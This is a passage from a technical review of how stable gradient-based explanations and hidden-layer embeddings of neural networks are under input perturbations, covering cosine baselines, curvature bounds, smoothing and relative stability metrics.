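Rajput's measurements show that the Jacobian approximation fails at stronger noise. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, the reported drift rose from 0.379 at $\sigma = 0.05$ to 0.929 at $\sigma = 0.20$, a factor of about 2.5. Under the approximation, four times as much noise should multiply a squared shift by 16 and an unsquared one by 4. (Drift is defined with squared distances, but another network's drift in the same table grows exactly in proportion to the noise, from 0.010 to 0.040, which suggests that the reported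 values are unsquared.) The Jacobian therefore predicts shifts better under faint noise than under the visible noise that many tests use.

### A high cosine with a changed prediction

Suppose a layer has two activations and a perturbation moves its embedding from $z = (10, 1)$ to $z' = (10, -1)$. Their dot product is 99 and both squared lengths are 101, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98. If the next layer classifies inputs by the sign of the second activation, the prediction flips.

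The cosine is high because both embeddings have a large first activation. If that activation is about 10 for every input, it does not distinguish one input from another. Centring removes this shared part by subtracting the mean embedding of a reference set of clean inputs. With a mean of $(10, 0)$, the two embeddings become $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and their cosine is −1.

A baseline from unrelated inputs would also have exposed the problem. Suppose half of all inputs have the embedding $(10, 1)$ and the other half $(10, -1)$. Two inputs chosen at random then have an average cosine of 0.99, so the perturbed input is less similar to its original than a random input would be on average. If $b$ is the average cosine for unrelated inputs, the adjusted score

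$$\frac{\cos(z,z') - b}{1 - b}$$

is 1 for an unchanged direction and 0 for a pair no more similar than unrelated inputs. In this example it is −1.

Distances are also easier to interpret against a baseline. Rajput divides the shift that paraphrasing causes in a sentence's embedding by the shift from comparable edits that are not paraphrases. The ratio was 0.860 for DistilBERT (a small version of BERT), 0.765 for standard BERT and 0.742 for large BERT. Paraphrases moved the embeddings at least about three quarters as far as the other edits did, which the raw distances for paraphrases would not show.

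Centring turns an embedding close to the mean into a very short vector, so a small perturbation can change its direction a lot. If a perturbation moves an embedding from $(10, 0.01)$ to $(10, -0.01)$, the centred cosine is again −1, although the shift is only 0.02. This shift would also flip the classifier in the example, but not one with its threshold at 0.5. A centred cosine should therefore be reported with the distance the embedding moved, preferably as a fraction of the typical distance between the embeddings of unrelated inputs.

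### One network, many possible cosines

Centring removes a shared offset, but activations can still differ in scale, and the largest ones dominate the cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that this scale can be arbitrary. They study linear recommender systems, which give each user and each item an embedding and predict a user's choices from the dot products of user and item embeddings. Multiplying one coordinate of every user embedding by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item embedding by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

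One common training objective does not determine these factors. For a model with as many dimensions as items, Steck and colleagues find a valid solution in which the cosine between any two different items is exactly zero, and another that makes the same predictions but has very different cosines. A second objective penalises the sizes of the two sets of embeddings separately, which makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the most useful ones.

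Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems. They also study the similarity between different items, not between an input and its perturbed copy. But a plain ReLU network has the same freedom. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(ca) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$. Dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ cancels the change, so the network's output stays the same for every input.

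In the two-activation example, shrinking the first activation tenfold gives $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with a cosine of 0, and shrinking it a hundredfold gives a cosine of −0.98. The prediction flips in all three versions of the network, while the cosine ranges from 0.98 to −0.98. Distance also depends on scale, since multiplying the second activation by 10 raises the absolute shift from 2 to 20.

Networks trained in the same way may still have comparable cosines, because training does not set these scales at random. The problem is most serious when comparing networks with different designs or training methods, as tests of the hypothesis across networks often do.

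Steck and colleagues suggest training a model for cosine similarity directly, computing similarities in the space of the original data, or standardising the data before training. If the network is already trained, one can instead standardise its activations by subtracting each unit's mean over clean inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. This cancels any rescaling of individual units, but it also gives units that barely vary as much influence as the others.

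The right baseline may also depend on the kind of input. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between BERT embeddings understate the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgements. The effect remained after they controlled for words with several meanings. In a test that perturbs sentences, a difference in word frequency could therefore look like a difference in robustness, unless the sentences being compared have similar vocabulary.

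### Blurred images in a masked autoencoder

*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare a network's representations of real images before and after blurring. The network was a masked autoencoder, in this case a vision transformer, which learned by reconstructing images with most of their patches missing and was then trained further for classification. The test used 50 ImageNet images from each of ten classes, at ten levels of blur. Each image's representation was the average of its patch embeddings, a vector of 768 numbers.

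The average cosine fell from 0.966 at the lightest blur to 0.790 at the strongest, while accuracy fell from 89.8% to 80.8%. At the strongest blur, correctly classified images had a cosine of about 0.915, and misclassified images about 0.289. If blurring leaves the embeddings' lengths roughly unchanged, as Shrivastava and colleagues observed, these two cosines correspond to relative shifts of 41% and 119%.

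The overall average does not show this split. Weighting the two groups by their share of the images gives an average of 0.795, close to the reported 0.790, but few images may have had a cosine near that value. When a study reports only an average cosine, readers can miss a minority of images whose embeddings have changed almost completely.

Every image received the same blur setting, so differences in blur strength cannot explain the gap. However, blur alters finely detailed images more than smooth ones, so the misclassified images may have changed more to begin with. The link between predictions and cosines also follows partly from the method, because the network classifies each image from the same averaged embedding that the cosine compares, and a prediction cannot change unless that embedding changes. This does not guarantee so large a gap, though, and deliberate attacks can change predictions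 while cosines stay high, as a later section describes.

The two groups are also not ideal for studying stability, because about 10% of the images were misclassified even at the lightest blur. Some images in the misclassified group may therefore have been misclassified before any blurring, possibly as the same wrong class. Shrivastava and colleagues did not centre the embeddings or report a cosine for unrelated images. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether 0.289 means that the network has lost all information about the original image or only some of it. The experiment supports a link between embedding changes and classification errors in one network, but it did not measure explanations.

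### Choice of layer and pooling

A deep network has many hidden layers, and a perturbation can affect them very differently. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, traced this in five language models that solved school mathematics problems containing typos and other surface errors. At each layer $\ell$, they averaged the embeddings over all positions in the text and computed the layer-wise divergence:

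$$D_\ell = 1 - \cos(\bar z_\ell, \bar z'_\ell)$$

The divergence followed one of two profiles. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, it was large in the early layers, and 21% to 60% of the initial divergence had disappeared by the final layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth, and almost none of the initial divergence disappeared except when homophones replaced words. The robustness ranking of two models can therefore change between an early layer and a late one. The profile also varied with model size. The ratio of late to early divergence was 1.59 in the version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and 4.10 in the version with 14 billion.

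The model with the higher divergence kept more of its correct answers. On three further kinds of typing error, Llama-3-8B had a final-layer divergence of 0.066 to 0.105, compared with 0.016 to 0.023 for Phi-3.5. Llama-3-8B still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved without errors in the text, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60% to 72% of its own. Labiosa and colleagues did not centre the embeddings, so part of the gap in divergence could reflect a different baseline in each model.

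Within a single model, the problems it failed after perturbation tended to show more divergence than the problems it still solved, mainly in the deeper layers. In Phi-3.5, the difference was near zero through layer 14 for most kinds of error and peaked in layers 28 to 32, at about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. Final-layer divergence alone is therefore a weak predictor of failure. If both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen failure has a higher divergence than a randomly chosen success only 61% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

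The layer that changes most may not be the one that most affects the answer. Labiosa and colleagues restored the clean activations of one layer at a time and counted how many wrong answers became correct. In Llama-3-8B, restoring one of the first few layers corrected the most answers, even though the divergence there was still small.

Before comparing embeddings, a researcher also has to decide how to combine the activations from different positions in an image or text. Averaging over positions, a form of pooling, is convenient and may be hard to avoid for texts with typos, because a typo can change the number of tokens the model splits the text into. But averaging can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose an image has two patches with embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a perturbation swaps them. The average is $(0.5, 0.5)$ before and after, so the cosine similarity between the two averages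 is 1. If the researcher instead joins the patch embeddings end to end, $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and the cosine similarity is 0.

The better choice depends on the purpose. The swap does not affect a classifier that uses only the average. But an attribution map shows where the important features are, so it could change considerably while the averaged embedding stays the same.

Some changes are easier to see in individual activations. Shrivastava and colleagues also examined the attention heads, the parallel parts of each transformer layer that combine information from different patches. For each class, they identified the features that were consistently active for clean images and counted how many remained active after perturbation. Moderate blur left most of them active. When they hid the patches the network attended to most, many features stayed active until 50% to 60% of those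 patches were hidden. Beyond that point, the count fell quickly, especially in the deeper layers.

### Measures of a whole set of embeddings

The measures so far apply to one input at a time. Others describe how a whole set of embeddings is arranged, and some of these have names that suggest robustness.

Rajput's Trajectory Deviation Index divides the average distance between inputs of the same class by the average distance between the centres of different classes. A low value means tight, well-separated classes. On a vision transformer for CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which uses images perturbed to cause errors, cut the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from 34.58 to 2.99 but raised the index from 1.093 to 1.353. The embeddings became less sensitive in absolute terms, but distances within classes grew relative to distances between them, so a smaller shift in the embeddings does not guarantee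 a better-organised representation.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of embeddings of the same inputs, usually from different networks or layers. In its linear form, each row of the matrices $X$ and $Y$ is the embedding of one input, after subtracting the mean of each column, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

CKA lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a whole set of embeddings, shifting it or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change CKA. This is useful for comparing networks, whose individual units have no natural correspondence, but it makes CKA unsuitable for measuring how far individual embeddings move. For example, suppose four inputs have the embeddings $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, and a perturbation rotates all four by 90 degrees. Each embedding then has a cosine of 0 with its original, but the CKA between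 the clean and perturbed sets is 1. A classifier trained on the clean embeddings could misclassify every perturbed input.

Two networks with a high CKA between them are not necessarily equally robust either. Rajput reports a CKA of 0.91 between the adversarially trained transformer and the normally trained one, although their Jacobian norms differ by more than a factor of ten.

Shesha, a 2026 measure of what its developer calls geometric stability, randomly splits the embedding coordinates into two halves, without perturbing the inputs. It then computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs, once for each half. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, averaged over many splits. It is high when the pairs of inputs that are close in one half are largely the same pairs that are close in the other. Unlike a CKA score, a Shesha score can change when the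 embeddings are rotated, because rotation can mix coordinates from the two halves.

A network can have a high Shesha score and still produce embeddings that move far when its inputs change. In tests on 170 pretrained vision models, the score on clean images was not consistently related to how much image corruption reduced the embeddings' usefulness for classification. There was no clear relationship on CIFAR-100, while on CIFAR-10, embeddings from models with higher scores tended to lose slightly more of their usefulness.

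## Why might the two be linked, and why need they not be?

The plain gradient and the hidden representation come from the same network, so one might expect them to be stable or unstable together. The chain rule partly supports this, but it also allows either to change without the other.

### Splitting the network at a layer

One can cut a network at the layer whose embeddings are of interest. The layers up to that point form an encoder $h$, which turns the input $x$ into the embedding $z = h(x)$. The remaining layers form a readout $r$, which turns the embedding into the class score, so $S_c(x) = r(h(x))$. By the chain rule, the gradient is

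$$\nabla S_c(x) = J(x)^\top g(x), \qquad g(x) = \nabla r(h(x))$$

Here $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian, and the readout gradient $g$ measures how fast the score changes with each hidden activation. For each pixel, the formula multiplies the pixel's effect on each activation by that activation's effect on the score, and adds up the products.

Let $J'$ and $g'$ be the values at the perturbed input $x' = x + \delta$. The change in the gradient is then the sum of two parts:

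$$J'^\top g' - J^\top g = \underbrace{(J' - J)^\top g'}_{\text{Jacobian part}} + \underbrace{J^\top (g' - g)}_{\text{readout part}}$$

The readout part links the explanation to the embedding because $g$ depends on the input only through the embedding. If the embedding stays the same, so does $g$, and if the readout is smooth, a small embedding shift changes $g$ only slightly. A small embedding shift does not limit the Jacobian part in the same way. The shift depends on how large the Jacobian is, while the Jacobian part depends on how fast the Jacobian changes, which is set by second derivatives, or curvature, and even a small Jacobian can change quickly.

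Which part matters depends on the layer. At the last hidden layer of most classifiers, the readout is a single weighted sum, so $g$ is the same list of weights for every input. The readout part is then zero, and the whole change in the map comes from the Jacobian. If the network is split right after the first weighted sums, before any nonlinear function, the encoder is linear and the whole change comes from the readout.

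Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a model in which the link is exact for small perturbations. The model computes one weighted sum, $z = w^\top x$, and applies a curved function $q$ to it. A small perturbation shifts the embedding by $w^\top\delta$ and changes every feature's gradient by the same fraction,

$$\frac{q''(z)}{q'(z)}\,w^\top\delta$$

The gradient changes in proportion to the shift in $z$, and the curvature of $q$ sets the ratio. Ghorbani and colleagues use the model to explain why explanations are fragile for inputs with many values. For example, if $w$ has length 1 and is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, changing every value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts $z$ by $388\epsilon$. Random changes of the same size typically shift it by about $\epsilon$.

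But this model cannot explain why a map's pattern changes. The gradient always points along $w$, so its entries all change by the same fraction, and the map stays constant after the normalisation that Ghorbani and colleagues apply. For the pattern to change, a network needs at least two hidden units with different weights, so that a perturbation can alter how much each contributes to the gradient.

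### A large shift with an unchanged gradient

Suppose an encoder leaves the first of two features as it is and multiplies the second by 100, and the readout adds the two results:

$$h(x) = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 100\end{pmatrix}x, \qquad r(z) = z_1 + z_2$$

The gradient is $(1, 100)$ for every input. Suppose a perturbation changes the input from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.01)$. The two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, but the embedding moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, a relative shift of 100%. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is 0.71. The score doubles from 1 to 2, but the prediction stays the same if every other class scores below 1.

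Gradient times input is less stable here than the plain gradient. It changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, as the embedding does, so its cosine similarity is also 0.71.

This agreement with the embedding depends on where the factor of 100 is. Moving it from the encoder to the readout leaves the scores and both attributions unchanged, but raises the cosine of the embeddings to 0.99995. Because hidden units can be rescaled in this way, as the previous section described, no strict law can connect the raw cosine of the embeddings with the stability of these attributions.

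### A tiny shift with a very different gradient

The opposite case needs an encoder with a fine ripple:

$$h(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x), \qquad h'(x) = 1 + \cos(1000x)$$

The readout passes the embedding on unchanged. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.00314$, the embedding moves by about 0.003, but the slope falls from 2 to 0. The feature therefore appears very important in an explanation at the first point and irrelevant in one at the second. The pattern repeats every 0.00628, so the same happens between $x = 0.999$ and $x = 1.002$, where the embedding shifts by only 0.3%.

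The encoder's slope is never more than 2, so the embedding moves at most twice as far as the input. The encoder's second derivative reaches 1,000, so an input step of 0.001 can change the slope by almost 1.

Real networks do not need an artificial ripple to behave like this, because every ReLU has a kink where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* uses a small example with two hidden units:

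$$S(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

At $(1, 1.001)$ only the first unit is active, and the gradient is $(0.71, 0.71)$. At $(1, 0.999)$ both are active, and the gradient is $(1.41, 0)$. The second feature goes from being as important as the first to having no effect. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.71, although the two hidden activations together move by less than 0.002. A shorter step across the kink would change the gradient just as much and the activations even less.

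### The curvature argument

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, trace unstable explanations to curvature. They first showed how far an attacker can control a map. They took pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as a dog and a cat, and adjusted the pixels of one until its map resembled the other's. With $E$ for the explanation and $f$ for the network's outputs, the algorithm minimised

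$$\|E(x') - E_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

The second term keeps the scores of all classes nearly constant, which is stricter than keeping only the predicted class. The experiments covered six explanation methods on VGG-16, a convolutional network, with 100 images for each method. All the images kept their predicted class, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001.

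To explain this, Dombrowski and colleagues consider all inputs with the same score for the predicted class. These inputs form a surface, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map, and the gradient at each input is perpendicular to the surface. If two nearby inputs on the surface have gradients in very different directions, the surface must bend sharply between them.

On a circle, for instance, a step along the edge turns the perpendicular by an angle equal to the step length divided by the radius. A step of 0.1 turns it by about 0.6 degrees if the radius is 10, but by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1. A circle's curvature is one divided by its radius. A surface with many dimensions has several principal curvatures, one for each direction in a perpendicular set.

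The bound applies to networks with the softplus function, a smooth version of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta a}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ gives a sharp bend, close to ReLU, and a small $\beta$ gives a gentle one. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two nearby inputs on the same surface,

$$\|n(x') - n(x)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x, x') \le \beta C\, d(x, x')$$

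where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature in the area, $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

The proof first shows that the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score, is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights. The surface's curvature equals the second derivatives along it divided by the length of the gradient, so the curvature is also limited if the gradient is never shorter than some positive minimum. Adding up the turns along the path gives the bound.

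Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the path between two inputs along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between them. Two images can therefore look almost identical and still be far apart along the surface. The bound is also weaker where the gradient is short, because the same second derivatives turn a short vector further than a long one. Gradient maps may therefore be especially easy to change where the score has nearly levelled off.

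This result covers only perturbations that leave the score constant. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 follow-up, removes this restriction and shows that the unscaled gradient can change by at most the largest Hessian norm times the length of the path between the inputs. Neither bound involves an embedding. Both are upper limits, so a network with high curvature could still have stable maps for most inputs.

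### What smoothing did

Since the bound is proportional to $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues tried lowering $\beta$. Their method, $\beta$-smoothing, replaces every ReLU with softplus when computing the explanation but leaves the network that makes the predictions unchanged. They found that a $\beta$ of around 1 worked well.

For all six methods, applying smoothing to manipulated images moved the maps away from the attacker's target and back towards the original map as $\beta$ fell. An attacker who knows about the smoothing could attack the smoothed maps directly. In a test of this attack with $\beta = 0.8$, the smoothed maps resembled the targets less than unsmoothed maps did, even though the changes to the images were as large or slightly larger.

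SmoothGrad protected the maps about as well as $\beta$-smoothing, but it needs a separate pass through the network for each of its 10 to 50 noisy copies, while $\beta$-smoothing needs only one pass. For a network with a single ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that averaging the gradient over a particular bell-shaped noise gives exactly the gradient of a softplus network. For deeper networks, they observed only that the two kinds of map look similar.

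In these experiments, lowering curvature made the maps harder to manipulate, which supports curvature as a cause of their instability. The experiments also show that explanations can become more stable without the embeddings becoming more robust, because smoothing did not change the network that made the predictions.

Smoothing may make explanations less faithful, since a smoothed map explains a network with different activation functions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) tested such networks on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Smoothing the activations of a trained ResNet-50 made its gradient maps almost impossible to attack, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. For a vision transformer, accuracy fell only from 67% to 59%. Softplus returns $\ln 2/\beta$ instead of 0 for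 an input of 0, and such differences can build up over many layers. Dombrowski and colleagues used other networks, so the result does not show that their maps were unfaithful, but it is a reason to check that a smoothed network still makes similar predictions.

### When curvature is limited

Limited curvature restores part of the link. Suppose the encoder's Jacobian changes by at most $B_h$ per unit of movement in the input, and the readout gradient by at most $B_r$ per unit of movement in the embedding. The two parts of the change in the gradient then satisfy

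$$\|\nabla S_c(x') - \nabla S_c(x)\| \le B_h\,\|g'\|\,\|\delta\| + B_r\,\|J\|\,\|z' - z\|$$

In the ripple example, $B_h$ is 1,000. A ReLU network has no finite limit because its slopes jump.

If both limits are small, a small perturbation can change the gradient only a little. But a small *embedding shift* does not guarantee a small gradient change, because the first term contains the size of the perturbation. Removing this dependence would require an encoder whose embedding moves at least $m$ times as far as the input, for some positive $m$. One could then replace $\|\delta\|$ with $\|z' - z\|/m$, and the whole bound would be a multiple of the embedding shift.

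Image classifiers cannot meet this condition at layers much smaller than the input. The averaged last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations for 150,528 input values, so there are always directions in which a small step leaves the embedding almost unchanged but can still change the gradient. Agarwal and colleagues derive a related bound for relative changes, which the next section covers.

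Small weights can also make embeddings and explanations stable together. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* derives limits on both the Jacobian and the Hessian of a fully connected softplus network with $L$ layers. If $P_m$ is the product of the Frobenius norms of the first $m$ weight matrices, the limits are

$$\|J\|_F \le P_L, \qquad \|H\|_F \le \frac{\beta}{4}\,P_L\,(P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_L)$$

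In a network with three layers, reducing each weight norm from 2 to 1 lowers the upper bound on the Jacobian from 8 to 1 and the upper bound on the Hessian from $28\beta$ to $0.75\beta$. For ReLU networks, the paper gives a similar bound that sums one term for each kink on the path, and each term again depends only on the weights.

Training with smaller weights could stabilise both the embeddings and the explanation maps, so there is reason to expect the two kinds of stability to be correlated across networks. Inputs to a single network all pass through the same weights, so the size of the weights gives no reason to expect a correlation across those inputs.

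Lowering $\beta$ reduces the limit on the Hessian but not the one on the Jacobian. In the 2020 experiments, networks trained with $\beta = 0.5$ had an average Hessian norm of 39, compared with 504 for $\beta = 10$, although their weight norms were almost the same. But a low $\beta$ alone does not guarantee a small Hessian, because a network with a different $\beta$ can compute exactly the same function if its weights and biases are rescaled.

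General bounds of this kind are often far above the changes that actually occur. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) passes ranges of values, instead of single values, through a particular network to calculate certified limits on how far its explanations can change. Developers can also use these limits as a constraint during training.

### Why the attribution method matters

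The analysis so far applies mainly to the plain gradient. The linear and ripple examples show that other methods can behave quite differently on the same network. In the ripple example, suppose the network adds a second feature, equal to 1, to the rippled first feature, which moves from 0.999 to 1.002. The table gives the cosine similarity before and after the perturbation.

| What is compared | Linear encoder | Ripple encoder |
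|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Gradient times input | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.003 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hidden activation times readout gradient | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The plain gradient is stable in the case where the embedding is unstable, and unstable in the other. SmoothGrad is stable in both cases because averaging over noisy inputs removes the ripple. Integrated Gradients matches the embedding's stability because it averages the slope over the path from the baseline, which also removes the ripple, and then multiplies by the input. This agreement is specific to networks that add up separate functions of each feature. In other networks, a stable class score fixes only the total of the Integrated Gradients attributions, so credit can still shift between features.

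Explanation methods also differ widely in stability on a trained network. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* reports the average correlation between the original and perturbed maps for one CIFAR-10 classifier under faint noise. The correlation was 0.32 for the plain gradient, 0.53 for Integrated Gradients, 0.78 for guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients at each ReLU, and 0.91 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the layers in shares that depend on the activations. The network's embeddings were the same for every method, so embedding shift cannot account for these differences.

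An explanation method can also be highly stable because it depends too little on the network. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes evidence that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image and that its maps hardly change when random numbers replace the learned weights in the top layers.

Grad-CAM has the most direct link to the hidden representation. A ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps $A^k$ over all $N$ positions and then takes a weighted sum, with weight $w_k$ for map $k$. Grad-CAM's weight for each map is therefore always $w_k/N$, and the heatmap before enlargement is

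$$E = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

The encoder's Jacobian does not appear in this formula, so its curvature has no separate effect. Replacing negative values with zero never increases the distance between two maps, so

$$\|E' - E\| \le \frac{\|w\|}{N}\,\|A' - A\|$$

If the feature maps change little, so does the heatmap. This guarantee limits only the absolute change, so a very faint heatmap could still change a lot relative to its magnitude. It also requires the full feature maps, not just their averages, to be stable. A stable heatmap does not imply stable feature maps, because large changes in the maps can cancel out in the weighted sum. In networks with several layers after the feature maps, such as VGG-16, the weights can vary with the input, so the heatmap's stability can also depend on the readout's curvature.

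Some explanations of transformers show attention weights, which describe how strongly the network draws on each patch. A transformer computes these weights from its hidden activations with the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If the activations feeding an attention layer stay the same, so does its attention map. How much the map reacts to a change depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores of two patches swap from $(0.1, -0.1)$ to $(-0.1, 0.1)$, the first patch's share falls from 55% to 45%. If the scores are 50 times larger, the same swap reduces its share from almost 100% to almost 0%.

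Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that for this reason input curvature does not govern the stability of attention maps. They relate stability instead to the entropy of attention, which is highest when attention is spread evenly over all patches. The lower the entropy a layer can reach, the further an attack could move its attention. Their proposition leaves out the size of the perturbation, so it describes how far an attack could move the map, not how far a small change to the image would move it. In their experiments, training methods that stabilised gradient maps often failed to stabilise attention maps.

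## Can one number relate the change in explanation to the change in representation?

The limits in the previous section depend on a network's curvature and weights. A more direct approach is to perturb an input and divide the change in its explanation by the change in its embedding. Agarwal and colleagues proposed this ratio in 2022, along with two related ones.

They object that the older Lipschitz ratio, which divides the change in explanation by the change in the input, ignores the network's hidden layers and assumes the network behaves the same way on similar inputs. Their two-layer toy network from the first section violates this assumption, since some perturbed points keep their class but have embeddings close to those of the other class. If the network classifies such a point by activating different neurons, a faithful explanation should change, but that change would raise the Lipschitz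 ratio and make the explanation look unstable.

### Three ratios

Let $E$, $z$ and $s$ be the explanation, the embedding and the output scores (before softmax) for an input $x$, and let $E'$, $z'$ and $s'$ be the same for a perturbed copy $x'$. The three measures are relative input stability (RIS), relative representation stability (RRS) and relative output stability (ROS):

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{E - E'}{E}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x - x'}{x}\right\|, \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

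$$\mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{E - E'}{E}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{z - z'}{z}\right\|, \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{E - E'}{E}\right\|}{\max\left(\|s - s'\|, \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The numerator is always the relative change in the explanation, calculated separately for each feature, so a score that rises from 0.2 to 0.3 contributes a change of 0.5. Using relative changes allows comparison between methods whose attributions have very different sizes. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The outer maximum is taken over the perturbed copies that keep the predicted class. Despite their names, all three metrics measure instability, so higher values are worse.

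ROS is for networks whose hidden layers are inaccessible. Its denominator is the absolute change in the output scores, so doubling all the scores would halve ROS even if the explanation changed by the same percentage.

Suppose a perturbation changes the input by 1%, the embedding by 40% and the explanation by 20%. RIS is 0.2/0.01 = 20, but RRS is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Under RRS, the large change in the embedding justifies a change in the explanation.

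However, RRS does not fully match the argument for it. If an explanation should change when the network's internal computation changes, then one that stays the same is wrong, yet its RRS would be 0, the best possible score.

### The bound on RIS

Agarwal and colleagues also derive a bound that connects RIS to RRS. It uses the layer's Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the layer $h$ can stretch distances:

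$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

For this derivation, a relative change is the length of the change divided by the length of the original vector. Let $\Delta_E$, $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_z$ be the relative changes in the explanation, input and embedding. Dividing both sides by $\|h(x)\|$ gives

$$\Delta_z \le L\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|h(x)\|}\,\Delta_x$$

Taking reciprocals reverses the inequality, and multiplying by $\Delta_E$ then gives

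$$\frac{\Delta_E}{\Delta_x} \le L\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|h(x)\|}\cdot\frac{\Delta_E}{\Delta_z}$$

This is true for every perturbed copy, so it is also true for the maxima:

$$\mathrm{RIS} \le L\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|h(x)\|}\,\mathrm{RRS}$$

The paper's appendix prints the ratio of lengths inverted, as $\|h(x)\|/\|x\|$ instead of $\|x\|/\|h(x)\|$. A layer that halves every input shows the error. The relative changes in the input and the embedding are equal, so RIS equals RRS. The layer's Lipschitz constant is 0.5, so the correct factor is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The printed factor is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which would require RIS to be at most a quarter of its own value.

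The bound is also much weaker for the feature-by-feature definitions. It must use the largest absolute input value divided by the smallest absolute activation instead of the ratio of lengths, and a single activation near zero makes this factor very large.

In the paper's experiment, RIS never exceeded the calculated bound. The bounds averaged 233% higher than the actual values, or about 3.3 times as large, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as tight. The change in the explanation appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, leaving only a limit on how far the layer can move the embedding, so the result is not evidence that explanations follow representations. The same bound applies to random attributions, one of the methods tested.

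### The experiment on tabular data

Agarwal and colleagues used three datasets: German Credit, with records of 1,000 bank clients; COMPAS, with 18,876 defendants released on bail; and Adult, with 48,842 people whose income the model classifies as above or below $50,000. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression model and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

They then drew 100 test points per dataset and made 50 perturbed copies of each, mostly by adding Gaussian noise. They explained every point with the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, and used random numbers as a control.

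No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad had the best RRS and ROS scores for the neural networks, beating the other methods by 12.7% on average. The paper plots the logarithms of the scores and does not specify whether this percentage refers to the logarithms or the scores, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

For every method, the median RIS was lower than the median RRS and ROS. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the strong influence of input differences on RIS, and conclude that RRS and ROS better capture the stability of the underlying model. The comparison does not support this, because the three measures divide by different quantities. A lower RIS may only mean that the perturbations changed the inputs by a larger percentage than the embeddings.

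The choice of layer also weakens the experiment. For the neural networks, the embedding was the hidden layer's weighted sums *before* the ReLU. These sums are a linear function of the input plus a constant, so a given perturbation shifts them by the same amount whatever the original input. Because the ReLU determines which neurons are active, the embedding shift cannot directly show whether the network switched to a different set of neurons. Detecting such switches was the main reason for introducing RRS.

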